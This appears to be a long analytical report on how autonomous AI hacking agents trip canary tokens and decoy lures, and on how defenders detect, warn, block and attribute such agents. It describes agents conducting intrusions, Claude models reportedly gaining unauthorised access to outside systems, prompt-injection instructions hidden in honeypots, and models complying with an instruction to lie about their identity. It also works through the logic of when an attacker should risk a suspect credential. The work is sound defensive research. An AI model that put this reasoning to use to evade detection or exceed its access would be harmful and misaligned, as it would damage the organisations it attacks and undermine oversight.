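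The ARTEX framework probably explains much of the result. It records which assets its agents have tested. In one run that Tracebit shows, they had tested 248 of 349, and the planning software had created task number 425 to review the rest. Because ARTEX tracks what is left, a model using it can search widely without being unusually inclined to explore.

Coverage like this would catch most attackers even if they chose targets at random. A team that tests 248 of 349 assets has a 71% chance of testing any particular decoy. With three decoys, the chance of testing at least one is

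1 − (101/349)³ = 0.98

so a near-perfect rate doesn't require agents to find decoys especially attractive. But the first touches came very early, long before a team could have tested most of the account. At least one canary was probably among the first things the agents looked at.

The nine lures make the 100% result harder to apply to an ordinary account. They gave agents more fake material to find, and some may have drawn agents into parts of the account they would otherwise have skipped. The median first touch came in under five minutes for five of the six models, which leaves little time for a long detour, but the first decoy an agent found could still have been a lure that raised its own alert.

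Tracebit's comparison runs had neither canaries nor lures. Agents reached an objective in 58 of those 60 runs, compared with 11 of 59 when both were present. This shows that the full set of traps disrupted attacks, but not how often ARTEX would touch canaries without lures. Tracebit could have measured the effect of the lures by running ARTEX in an account that had canaries but no lures.

### Are more capable models harder to deceive?

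Tracebit wrote in its October 2026 study that it had "already found more capable models harder to deceive". If that extends to canaries, the high trigger rates may not last.

GPT-6 Astra's ARTEX runs offer some support. The model took three times as long to touch a canary as the next slowest model, and it is probably the strongest attacker of the six. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened practice network in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

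But GPT-6 Astra still touched a canary in all ten runs, and touching one late may not show caution. A model that thinks longer before each action will reach everything later, including decoys. The harness or the lures may also have slowed it. In Tracebit's October tests, where the baseline account had ordinary canaries but no lures, Astra's runs lasted nine minutes on average, and it completed an average of 2.4 objectives per run. In ARTEX it typically took longer than nine minutes just to touch its first canary. Counting the actions before the first touch would help distinguish caution from slowness.

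The October study has stronger evidence that models differ. When the account contained all nine lures, Astra reached an objective in eight of ten runs, Claude Opus in three of ten and GLM in two of ten. The other four models reached none in 40 runs. Astra was clearly better at finding real targets among the fakes, but that is a different skill from avoiding alarms, because an agent can set off a canary, realise that it has found a decoy and continue to a real target.

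Astra's advantage also disappeared in ARTEX, where it reached no objectives in ten runs with the lures. If its true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap as large as eight versus zero would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. So something about the harness or set-up mattered a great deal, and a ranking of models from one test may not hold in another.

Tracebit argues that developers will struggle to train an agent that attacks well and doesn't fall for deception, because an attacking agent has to explore unfamiliar systems and follow promising leads. If so, high trigger rates are likely to continue, though the company admits that it is "naturally biased" on this point. The argument is more convincing for touches than for uses, since an agent has to read a secret to judge it but doesn't have to try the password inside.

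Better attackers could also touch fewer decoys because they find a real weakness sooner, even if they are no more suspicious. In the October baseline, agents reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs, 41 of them within five minutes. More efficient models may leave more of an account unexplored, and they would be most likely to miss every canary in an account with only one or two.

### No people attacked the same account

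Tracebit's guide to detecting AI attacks says that agents touch more decoys than careful people do. The range results are consistent with this claim but can't test it, because every attacker was an agent.

Tracebit says it would like to run 100 outside red teams against its product "day in, day out", but that this is neither affordable nor practical, so it uses cheaper software agents instead of people. Astra's model fees averaged $5.55 per run in the October baseline. At that price, 951 runs would cost about $5,300.

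Tracebit's canaries caught two red teams that were testing Riot Games. They caught the more recent one within minutes of the start, about as quickly as they caught ARTEX. However, Tracebit chose to publicise these two successes, and calculating a trigger rate would also require a count of the red teams its canaries missed. Decoys may also have been easier or harder to avoid in Riot Games' systems than in Tracebit's range.

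Ten red teamers would be enough for a useful experiment. Suppose Tracebit gave each of them a copy of the account from the ARTEX test. If just two avoided every canary, the difference from ARTEX, which triggered canaries in all 59 of its runs, would be statistically significant (p = 0.02 on a standard exact test). Recruiting ten people is realistic, since Lin and colleagues recruited that many professionals for their comparison with ARTEMIS.

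The people might also touch a canary every time, as all 60 red teamers who faced decoys in the Tularosa study did. The rate per run would then not distinguish people from agents, and researchers would have to compare how soon each group touched a canary, how many it touched and whether it used any planted credentials. Tularosa participants took an average of 12 or 21 minutes to set off their first alert, depending on whether they had read a warning. Most ARTEX runs were faster, but the decoys in Tularosa were machines on an office network, so the times don't fairly measure the difference between people and agents.

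Tracebit already has some of the records needed for a better comparison. Its October study counts "canary-targeting AWS activities", which could show whether an attacker interacted with canaries once or repeatedly. Separate counts for listing a decoy, reading it and trying a credential would be even more useful.

### One company built the account and the canaries

Tracebit designed the attack routes, placed the decoys where it expected attackers to look, wrote the agents' instructions and decided which runs to count. Any of these choices could have made its canaries look more effective, even unintentionally. A customer's account would have unplanned weaknesses, and some might be far from any canary.

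Another problem is how the company develops new decoys. An engineer builds a prototype, an agent tests it in the range, and the engineer improves it, drops it or adds it to the product. This is sensible, but it selects decoys that worked in this range against these models, and they may work less well elsewhere. The concern applies more to the lures than to the ordinary canaries, which Tracebit originally designed to deceive people.

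Careful placement isn't a flaw in itself, because a defender who buys canaries would also try to put them where intruders will look and make them match their surroundings. The results may therefore be a fair estimate of what well-placed canaries can do in a small account when agents are told to explore, but they are a poor estimate of what an average customer would see.

An independent test could remove much of the doubt. One team would build the account and its weaknesses, and a second would place the canaries without knowing where the weaknesses were. Roh and colleagues did something similar with web applications, using a model to plan the decoys without giving it a description of the real weakness.

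### Why other ranges have so little to add

Most cyber ranges are built to test whether a model can complete an attack, so their designers have little reason to record contact with decoys. The UK's AI Security Institute runs some of the most demanding ranges. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute's Zero Energy range imitates a hardened company network and took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and, unlike in earlier ranges, planted no weak path for models to find.

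GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, typically in 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, typically in 42.6 hours. An agent that spends that long looking for a way through an unfamiliar network would have many chances to touch decoys. The test would have been a valuable check on Tracebit's figures, since the institute doesn't sell canaries and hadn't designed a route for the agents to follow.

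Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching. In an earlier post, the AI Security Institute said its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Without a penalty, an agent that triggers a hundred alarms scores as well as one that triggers none. The results show what a model can do when nobody interferes, but not how many of those successful attacks a defender would have noticed.

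Adding decoys would complicate the institute's main measurement. An agent that wasted hours on a fake server might fail an attack it could otherwise have completed, and the results would then understate its abilities. Evaluators could run each model with and without decoys, as Tracebit does, but that would double the work. Successful GPT-6 Astra attacks cost a median of $429 each, so it would also be more expensive than testing in Tracebit's smaller account.

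Researchers outside government also have trouble testing many of the strongest models, which refuse to attack or have safeguards that block attacks. Tracebit needed special permission from Anthropic to test Claude Opus, on the condition that it use Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. An independent group repeating the work would need similar arrangements with each developer, or would have to use models that anyone can download.

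Ensign InfoSecurity, a Singapore security company, tested ten leading models in a study released in August 2026. Chee reports that all ten broke into the test system, which Ensign considered a trivial task, but at least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. These results measure the models' progress, not their contact with decoys. They still suggest that a canary credential deep inside a network may catch fewer agents than a decoy near the point of entry, because a model that often fails to collect real credentials will also miss many planted ones.

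## Why agents act on bait, and what a warning changes

Most tests don't penalize agents for setting off alarms, which is probably one reason agents act on bait so often. Researchers don't seem to have tested this directly by adding a penalty and changing nothing else. Experiments with warnings suggest that the missing penalty isn't the whole explanation. Agents with no reason to avoid alarms should carry on much as before after a warning, but far fewer took over the account when Tracebit told them that deception might be present. The warned agents may still have touched just as many decoys.

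### Four possible causes

Most tests don't penalize agents for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute's ranges have no such penalty. Tracebit ends a run only when the agent compromises the environment, gives up or runs out of time, so an agent that opens a canary early in the run can continue the attack. The agent's score depends on the objectives it reaches. These conditions could easily encourage agents to try everything, but any effect on trigger rates is conjecture because the same agents weren't also tested with a penalty. Ghifiardi's server cut off any agent that used the canary key, but that rule applied in every session with a canary, so the results can't show whether the prospect of losing access would have made the agent more careful.

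Agents may also act on bait because their instructions ask for results and don't mention stealth. Dawson and Wood's agents, which had neutral instructions, often behaved conspicuously. But in July 2026, Tracebit told agents to explore the account fully, achieve as much as they could and act stealthily where possible, and none completed an attack without raising a canary alert. The first two requests may have outweighed the request for stealth. Every agent received the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much mentioning stealth changed their behavior.

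Agents are noisy in real intrusions too. Google's incident responders say that attack frameworks such as ARTEX trade stealth for speed, and Tracebit summarises three of the responders' cases. In one, an agent generated 240 log events while trying to take control of a server through its database. In another, an agent listed more than 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and machines. In the third, an agent used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 employees. The cases don't show whether the operator's instructions, the harness or the model caused the noise.

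Training may also explain why agents act on bait, though this is more speculative. In many hacking exercises, a password left in a file is part of the intended solution, so a model that learned from such exercises might treat any password it finds as something to use. METR (2026), which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, found that agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary. An agent that tries a password finds out whether it works, but it gets little feedback from which to learn to stay unnoticed. METR's finding isn't about decoys, though, and doesn't show that training causes the weakness.

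Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which the model might have had internet access. This could happen if a model treats everything it encounters as part of an exercise, but the incidents could have other causes, and we can't infer from them how Claude would treat a decoy.

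One result in *Hacking the Hackers* counts slightly against the training explanation. Two small models specialised for security work, WhiteRabbitNeo and Foundation-Sec, took the bait in 72% and 63% of their answers, against an average of 78.5% across all 21 models. If security training taught models to grab planted credentials, these two should probably have scored above average. But they may have learned from security texts instead of exercises, and the study reports no figures for the same models before they were specialised. A better test would train two copies of one model, one on exercises that penalise taking decoys and the other on exercises without decoys. Future models may learn about decoys anyway, since Tracebit expects its own research to end up in their training data.

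The fourth explanation is that a model's stated reasoning doesn't govern its actions. Researchers have measured this only in a questionnaire, where models attacked nearly three-quarters of the traps they had identified, and the models that named traps most often were no better at avoiding them. Evidence from live attacks is anecdotal. For example, Tracebit quotes the model GLM-5.3 writing "The treadmill MUST end somewhere" while it was engaged with one of the company's lures.

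This last explanation partly restates the behaviour it is meant to explain. A model that suspects a trap and attacks it may be ignoring the suspicion, or it may have considered it and decided that the attempt was still worthwhile.

### When trying a suspect credential makes sense

A simple calculation shows how an attacker can suspect a trap and still be right to try it. Let p be the chance that a credential is real, V the value of the access it would give, and C the cost of detection if it turns out to be a canary. On average, trying the credential gains pV and loses (1 − p)C. An intruder should therefore try it when

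pV > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(V + C) > C. Dividing by V + C then gives the lowest chance worth taking:

p > C/(V + C)

The table compares two attackers who both estimate a 30% chance that a credential is real. The values of V and C are invented, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

| Attacker | V | C | Should try if p is above | Average result of trying when p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
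| Person with much to lose | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 3 − 28 = −25 |
| Agent with little to lose | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 3 − 0.7 = +2.3 |

Both attackers think the credential is probably fake, but trying it makes sense only for the agent. The agent might write "this looks like a honeypot" in its transcript and then try to log in. An observer would count that as recognition without avoidance, but the agent would not have made an error of judgement.

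The questionnaire had no penalty for a wrong mark, so C and the threshold were both zero, and it made sense to mark any line with even a small chance of being useful. People answered under the same rule but attacked fewer than half of the decoys. They may have been saving effort, or following habits from jobs in which mistakes have consequences.

An agent's C might be low because its operator can start another copy for a few dollars, whereas a person who is detected may lose weeks of work, reveal their tools or risk arrest. But the operator bears the consequences of detection, and the agent will consider them only if its instructions or training lead it to. A spy agency that has worked hard to find a single way into a network has a high C, even if its agent behaves as though C were 1. Such an agent would set off alarms that the agency would much rather avoid.

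V is lower when an agent already has a working route to its goal, because another credential adds little. If V is 0.5 and C is 1, the agent should use a credential only if it is at least 67% likely to be real. This may be why the agents in the AgentSnare study ignored most bait when they had a better lead, and why the agent in Ghifiardi's first study did the same after it had found a real key.

C can also change during an attack. Intruders who believe defenders have already noticed them lose little by setting off a second alarm, so they may become less careful after the first. One mistake could then lead to several alerts in quick succession, so the number of alerts per attack is a poor measure of how careful an attacker was at the start.

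The calculation applies to deliberate choices, so it explains attempts to use a credential better than it explains touches. Someone who scans a whole network doesn't assess each machine separately.

### Separating low stakes from poor judgement

If agents act on bait because they have little to lose, giving them more to lose should change their behaviour. A researcher could test this by putting the same agent in two copies of an account. An alert would have no consequences in the first copy, but in the second, any alert would end the run and cancel everything the agent had achieved, and the agent would know this from the start. An agent that correctly estimated a 30% chance that a suspect credential was real would stop trying such credentials once C rose from 1 to 40. An agent that wrongly estimated a 90% chance would continue, because 90% is above even the higher threshold.

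Researchers could also ask the agent to estimate p before each attempt. If the agent has good judgement, about 30% of the credentials it rates at 30%, for example, would be real. If it also weighs costs, it would rarely try credentials below some value of p, and that value would rise with the penalty. An agent whose reasoning doesn't govern its actions might estimate p accurately but try credentials regardless. Asking about fakes may put the agent on its guard, and researchers could measure that effect with a control group that isn't asked.

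A third test would offer an agent a credential it has no reason to want. Ghifiardi ran into such a case by accident, during an exercise with several attacking agents and one that played a legitimate user. The legitimate user's agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the page that held the canary key, chose that key over its own and lost its access. Since it already had a working key, V was close to zero and the threshold was close to 1. Even a tiny C should have deterred it, so poor judgement is a better explanation than low stakes.

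The case involved one run of a very small model. In another of Ghifiardi's exercises, which used a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. Three attacking agents in that exercise used the canary and lost their access. They then made 58 more requests, including some that retried the canary minutes later, and the server refused them all. A key that has just failed is less likely to be real, and each agent was limited to 40 requests. Their persistence again looks more like poor judgement than a willingness to take risks, though larger models might give up sooner.

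Other research also points to flaws in judgement. METR found that agents are weak at modelling adversaries, and spotting a decoy means imagining what a defender might have planted. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes defences that exploit weaknesses of language models, including biases, limited memory and the way models break text into units. Some of these defences are honeytokens designed specifically for language models. If an agent takes bait because of such a weakness, warning it about the consequences of setting off alarms might not help much.

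An agent can act on bait both because the stakes are low and because its judgement is poor. An operator can change the stakes with a sentence in the instructions, but improving the agent's judgement may require a better model. So if low stakes are the main cause, high trigger rates could fall quickly once operators start to care about detection.

### Warned people searched more and logged in less

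Warnings partly test this calculation because they lower p without necessarily changing V or C. A warning makes every credential and machine look less trustworthy, including the real ones. Suppose it cuts p from 0.9 to 0.6. The person in the table, who needs 0.8, stops trying credentials, while the agent, which needs only 0.09, continues. Warnings should therefore make careful people use fewer decoys and complete fewer attacks, but have little effect on agents that have little to lose.

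The Tularosa study tested a vague warning on professional red teamers. The table compares the two groups of 30 who faced decoys.

| Measure | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first alert | 20.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Touch alerts per person | 12,677 | 17,903 |
| Scan alerts per person | 412 | 543 |
| Probe alerts per person | 892 | 711 |
| Login-attempt alerts per person | 461 | 118 |
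| People who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 (73%) | 11 (37%) |

Half as many people tried to log in to a decoy when they had read the warning. The 95% confidence interval for the warned group runs from 22% to 54%. But the warned group contacted more decoys, and sooner. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think many warned participants went looking for the deception, and one participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

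Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think logins fell in the warned group because its members made less progress and so reached the login stage less often. They doubt that suspicion of the decoys explains the fall, because the group kept setting off decoy alerts throughout the day. Attacks on real machines give their view some support. Network records show that people in the warned group tried the EternalBlue attack on real machines an average of 0.9 times each, compared with 2.9 times in the unwarned group.

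The two interpretations are hard to separate because someone who distrusts every machine will attack fewer real ones as well as fewer decoys, and so make less progress. Neither interpretation explains well why warned participants aimed Metasploit at an average of 3.4 individual decoys each, twice as many as unwarned participants. They may have been trying to find out which machines were fake. To tell caution from slow progress, researchers would need to know when participants considered a login and decided against it.

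Another group of 28 people read the warning but had no decoys on their network. They reported an average of 4.8 successful break-ins, compared with 8.4 for the group that had neither a warning nor decoys. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, but some participants blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there, and one complained that the network "was filled with deception".

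The wording of a warning may matter too. In an earlier pilot study, researchers told participants specifically to expect decoy systems, and the participants started more slowly. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the vaguer Tularosa warning made people curious instead. They also note that participants faced no real consequences and so may have felt less need for caution. C was therefore low in the calculation. An intruder who risked losing months of work might respond to the same warning by avoiding unfamiliar machines.

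### Warned agents succeeded less often

In its June 2026 benchmark, Tracebit told some agents that deception might be present. Tracebit reports that the share achieving full compromise fell from 20% to 3% with this warning. The company's July paper defines full compromise as administrator access plus a lasting foothold in the account. The blogger hrbrmstr describes the test as a replication of Tularosa and reports a big drop in success for Claude Opus 4.7.

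Chance probably doesn't explain the drop. About 55 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, and the benchmark had 951 runs in all. But Tracebit had an interest in the result, because it benefits if customers believe the mere possibility of decoys holds agents back. Brucato used the warning's effect to promote a webinar.

The result doesn't fit the prediction that agents with little to lose should ignore a vague warning. For the agent in the earlier table to stop, the warning would have to convince it that a credential had less than a 9% chance of being real. There are at least three other ways the warning could have worked:

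- It may have raised C as well as lowering p, because an agent might infer from the mention of decoys that its operator wants to avoid detection.
- Agents may have spent their time checking whether resources were genuine and had less left for the attack.
- Agents may have avoided conspicuous steps, such as creating a lasting foothold, while still exploring widely.

Transcripts of the runs could help distinguish between these explanations. For example, if the last one is correct, warned agents would still gain administrator access about as often as before.

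A warning doesn't always reduce success. When Vero and colleagues told agents that a web application might be a honeypot, success against real applications hardly changed for three of the four agents and rose for the other. Each of those agents had one application to attack and one goal. An agent in Tracebit's account could choose among hundreds of resources, so it could abandon any that seemed suspicious and try others until none were left. This might explain why the results differed, although the experiments also used different models and harnesses.

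Prior knowledge about deception can matter even more than a general warning. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that agents given this knowledge recognised honeypots far more often.

### Fewer successes don't mean fewer touches

The 20% and 3% figures measure completed attacks, so the fall doesn't show whether warned agents touched fewer decoys. Suppose 100 warned agents attack an account and three take it over. The success rate is 3% whether all 100 touched a canary or only 50 did, but in the second case the defender would miss half the attacks.

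Tracebit's figure of 95.9% can't show how a warning changes the share of all runs with an alert, because it covers only agents that gained administrator access. If a warning causes more agents to fail to gain that access, the figure covers a smaller and possibly more skilled group. It could stay at 95.9% while the share of all runs with an alert rose or fell.

The timing suggests that a warning might not prevent many touches. The median first touch in the benchmark came in under two minutes, according to Tracebit. An agent is usually still finding out what the account contains at that point. To avoid an early alert, a warned agent would have to be careful from its first few commands, before it had learned what normal resources in the account looked like.

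In the ARTEX runs, Tracebit's traps kept most agents from reaching an objective, but the agents still touched a canary in every run. One trap was the fake report that labelled real resources as honeypots, so some agents had probably read a kind of warning. However, they may have read it after first touching a canary, and eight other traps also affected their behaviour.

People in the Tularosa study who were warned about decoys touched more of them but tried to log in to fewer. If AI agents respond the same way, a warning might increase alerts from decoys that trigger when read, such as fake stored secrets, and reduce alerts from canary credentials, which trigger when someone tries to log in. A defender deciding whether to give a warning would need to know both effects and how many attacks the warning prevents.

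### The report that labelled real targets as decoys

A defender can also plant a warning for the attacker to find. In its October 2026 study, Tracebit placed a fake report in the cloud account that looked like the results of an authorised test attack and labelled real targets as canaries. It tested four models, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, with about ten runs each in each set-up. Without the report, the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs. With the report and none of the other lures, they did so in 2 of 40 runs, or 5% (confidence interval 1% to 17%).

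Some agents accepted the warning and stopped early, even though the targets were open to attack. An attacker with nothing to lose would have tried at least one, so this is further evidence that low stakes don't fully explain how agents behave. These agents either believed the warning almost entirely or acted as though an alarm would harm them. With V at 10 and C at 40, an agent would leave a target alone even if it thought the target was 70% likely to be real.

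Models may also trust a written label more than their own suspicions. In the questionnaire, a model had to infer from a few lines that something was a trap, and it usually attacked anyway. The fake report explicitly labelled resources as traps. Agents that trusted it would be showing poor judgement of a different kind, because anyone with access to the account could have written it. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the labels in a less authoritative source, such as an anonymous note, and seeing whether agents returned to the real targets.

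Not every model showed this effect. According to Tracebit, GPT-6 Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it. The report listed resources that really were vulnerable, so an agent that doubted the labels could have used it to find the best targets. The headline figure of 2 in 40 may also overstate the effect on a typical model. It covers four of the seven models in the study, and those four reached no objectives when Tracebit combined all nine lures, which suggests they were the easiest to mislead.

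A working company would find it hard to reproduce this result exactly. Tracebit could label the vulnerable resources because it had created the weaknesses, but a defender who knows about a weakness would normally fix it. In Ghifiardi's experiment, removing the leak stopped every theft. A fake report might be more useful for protecting valuable resources whose weaknesses nobody has found yet, but Tracebit didn't test that.

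The figures also count only successful attacks. An agent that reads the report and stops has fewer chances to touch a decoy, so the report could reduce alerts as well as thefts. But one that searches for targets missing from the report might explore more of the account and touch more decoys. Tracebit recorded how often agents' actions targeted canaries, so it should be able to tell which happened more often.

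### Why the questionnaire seems to disagree

Tracebit found that agents told about deception became much less successful, whereas models in the Horizon3.ai questionnaire recognised deception and attacked anyway. hrbrmstr considers this apparent conflict the most practically interesting one in the research. He says the Horizon3.ai researchers want further work on whether the environment, the prompts, the type of decoy or something else explains it.

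Much of the conflict between the two results comes from measuring different outcomes. The questionnaire measured whether a model would act on a decoy, while Tracebit measured whether an agent would take over an account. A warned agent could open every decoy it found, become unsure which resources were real and never finish the attack, which would be consistent with both results.

The questionnaire also had no unwarned group. Every model could mark lines as traps, so every model knew traps were possible. The 78.5% rate is therefore closer to a rate for warned models. It shows that a warning doesn't stop models from choosing bait, but not whether it makes them choose bait less often.

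Small changes in caution can also add up over a long attack. Suppose taking over an account requires ten steps and an agent has the same chance of completing each. A success rate of 20% then corresponds to an 85% chance per step, because 0.85¹⁰ is about 0.20. A rate of 3% corresponds to a 70% chance per step. A warning that lowered each chance by only 15 percentage points could therefore produce Tracebit's result. In a questionnaire with one decision per item, the same change would look much smaller. Real attacks don't consist of ten equal steps, but most require several decisions in a row.

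Hesitation also hinders an agent more in a live attack. The models in the questionnaire could mark as many lines as they liked, so marking a doubtful one didn't rule out a better one. An agent in a cloud account has limited time and memory, and if it investigates every resource that might be fake, it may run out of both before it finds a way in.

Two fairly simple experiments would show how much the two studies really disagree. Horizon3.ai could repeat the questionnaire with a prompt that doesn't mention traps and see whether the models choose more bait. Tracebit could repeat its warning test and report separately how many agents opened a decoy, tried a planted credential and took over the account. If warned agents opened as many decoys as before but took over the account less often, the two studies would agree. If they opened far fewer, the questionnaire would be a poor guide to what agents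 do in a live attack.

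## After the alert: warning time, attribution and false alarms

A decoy alert helps a defender only if it leaves time to respond and is reliable enough to act on quickly. In Tracebit's June benchmark, canaries sent an alert a median of 8 minutes before the agent's first critical action, according to Brucato. Most security teams would struggle to respond that fast. Software can respond in under a second, but it may also cut off a company's own AI agents.

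### Eight minutes is short for a person

Lead time is the time between the first alert and the first damaging action. In that time, the defender has to receive the alert, decide that it's genuine and cut off the intruder's access. The median lead time was about 8 minutes, so a team that needs that long would be too late in about half of the attacks. The median doesn't show how many attacks left only a few seconds.

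Slow delivery can use up the warning time before anyone reads the alert. In 2017, for example, Thinkst's emails could take 20 minutes to arrive.

Lead times may also have shrunk since June. In Tracebit's October tests, agents in an account with ordinary canaries and no lures reached an objective within five minutes in 41 of 71 runs. In those 41 runs, even an immediate alert would have given the defender at most five minutes' warning. The comparison is rough because a "critical action" in the June benchmark may not mean the same thing as an "objective" in the October tests.

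Real intrusions often take longer. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says some attackers using ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by Google's incident responders, describes similar attacks. In Tracebit's summary of Google's findings, one attacker took about four hours to get from a first compromised account to deep access, and in one case 15 minutes. A canary touched early could therefore give hours of warning or very little. Tracebit's own agents start with working keys in a fairly small account, which probably shortens their attacks.

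Lures might lengthen the lead time by wasting the attacker's time after the alert. In one run with nine lures, agents using GLM-5.3 in ARTEX touched a canary after 5 minutes 24 seconds and reached an objective after 54 minutes 18 seconds, a lead time of almost 49 minutes. But Tracebit chose this run as an illustration, so it may not be typical. Subtracting Tracebit's published medians wouldn't give a typical lead time either, because they cover different runs. For Kimi K3, the median first touch comes from ten runs, but the time to an objective comes from the only run that reached one.

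A long lead time doesn't help if nobody responds. Hugging Face's system detected the July 2026 attack but failed to rate it as critical or alert the on-call team, the company admits in a passage quoted by Cox. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents gained the ability to run code on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The agents therefore had access to the servers for nearly two days.

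Cox argues that staff would have found a canary alert easier to escalate. That's plausible, although Cox's company sells canary credentials.

### Blocking an intruder in a third of a second

In his third study, Ghifiardi tested whether software could act on an alert without waiting for a person. He set up a rented server with his mock records service, a decoy login service and a gateway that controlled access to the records. A scripted attacker received a valid key, so that only the alert could stop it from taking the records.

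When the attacker logged in to the decoy, the decoy sent an alert. According to the logs, the gateway blocked that attacker 13 milliseconds after the decoy recorded the login. The gateway refused the attacker's next request for records within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client on the same system then completed all 100 of its requests.

An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds. Two measurements are too few to establish a typical response time, and Ghifiardi didn't test the system under heavy use. But even if a real company's system were a hundred times slower, it would respond in about 30 seconds, well within Tracebit's 8 minutes.

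Automatic blocking also creates a new risk, because an intruder who could send fake alerts could lock out legitimate users. Ghifiardi's gateway therefore accepted alerts only from the decoy's verified address, checked a digital signature on each one, and rejected any that were repeated or more than 30 seconds old. When the attacker submitted a forged alert, the system rejected it. However, the gateway identified clients by network address, so blocking one client could also block other people who shared that address.

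The fourth study, in which several agents attacked at once, shows that most of the delay is likely to come from the time agents take to use a canary key. In one exercise, three agents used the key 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the server gave it to them. Blocking was so fast that this wait made up nearly all of the delay. A decoy that alerted defenders when an agent read it would have done so most of a minute sooner, but it would probably have produced more false alarms.

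Blocking one agent doesn't stop the others. Two of the five attackers in that exercise never used the canary and kept their access. They stole nothing, but that may have been luck, because all 90 requests for the protected records in the exercise went to an address that didn't exist. A defender facing a group of agents needs to block whatever the agents share, such as a stolen account.

The FBI now recommends automatic containment of AI attacks, with human approval still required for payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026).

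### Was it an agent or a person?

The source address and software name in a canary alert don't prove that the intruder is an agent. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may change or fake the software name. A person and an agent can also leave almost identical records if they try the same key with the same tool.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025), from Palisade Research, describes an early attempt to tell AI agents from attack scripts and people. The researchers ran decoy servers at ten internet addresses for about three months and hid instructions to language models in the text that the servers returned. An ordinary attack script can't follow such an instruction, but a curious person can, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own GPT-4o test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed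 several seconds to read and type. Both tests were necessary because most ordinary scripts were as fast as the agents.

By January 2025, the servers had recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, seemed to involve agents. The true number could be lower, because one of the eight often paused for more than ten seconds between commands and may have been a person. It could also be higher, because the servers would have missed any agent that ignored the hidden instructions. These counts can't give a trigger rate, because every attacker counted had already touched a decoy.

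Hidden instructions probably work less well today. Pasquini and colleagues hid a request for the attacker's identity in a decoy and ran five recent models against it. No agent gave its model's true name in any of the 30 runs. In all 21 runs where the researchers could fairly judge the agent's reaction, the agent recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of those it went on to call the server a trap.

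Other decoys are meant to identify agents without giving them instructions. CHeaT, a tool that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues released in 2025, automatically inserts their honeytokens for language models. A honeytoken that only a language model would react to could raise an alarm and identify the intruder as an agent in a single contact. The tool uses 15 techniques, most of which don't rely on hidden instructions. It protected all 11 practice machines in the researchers' tests against agents, but those tests don't show how often a person would set off the traps.

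Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that ask for information in return for fake secrets. One imitates a service that releases deployment keys, and requires the attacker to name the model it is using and write several short documents, such as a risk assessment. The researchers identify the model from the name or, if the name is missing or invalid, from the writing style. Across 15 models, they identified the correct one in 90% to 92% of runs. A separate decoy identified the harness in 92% of runs, partly by delaying a reply and recording how the attacker's software handled the wait.

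The model names are useful only if attackers don't hide them. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the models complied in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of identifying them by name fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identifying them by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

Every attacker in these experiments was an agent, so the experiments don't show how often the method would mistake a person for one. The method also needs a fairly long exchange, and an attempt to use a canary key may leave only a single line in a log. Thinkst has a decoy that asks visiting agents many questions, but the company says that agents sometimes invent the answers.

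Mistaking people for agents matters most when agents are rare. Suppose a test correctly labels 90% of agents but also labels 5% of people as agents. If 1% of intruders are agents, only 15% of those labelled as agents really are. If half of intruders are agents, the figure is 95%. The real share is unknown but has probably risen quickly. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, said it didn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. By early November 2026, according to the FBI, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

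### Why real break-ins don't give a trigger rate

Even if every alert were correctly attributed to an agent or a person, a defender couldn't calculate trigger rates without knowing how many intruders of each kind set off no alert. Suppose 100 intruders trigger decoys, and investigators correctly identify 60 as agents and 40 as people. If 62 agents and 80 people broke in altogether, the rates are 97% for agents and 50% for people. If 120 agents and 44 people broke in, the rates are 50% for agents and 91% for people. The same alerts are therefore consistent with agents being either easier or harder to catch than people.

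Many intrusions also involve a person and an agent. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which a human operator directed a hierarchy of agents to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Microsoft says in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) that established hacking groups use ARTEX to speed up their existing work. If an agent finds a canary key and its operator decides whether to try it, the alert partly reflects the operator's judgement.

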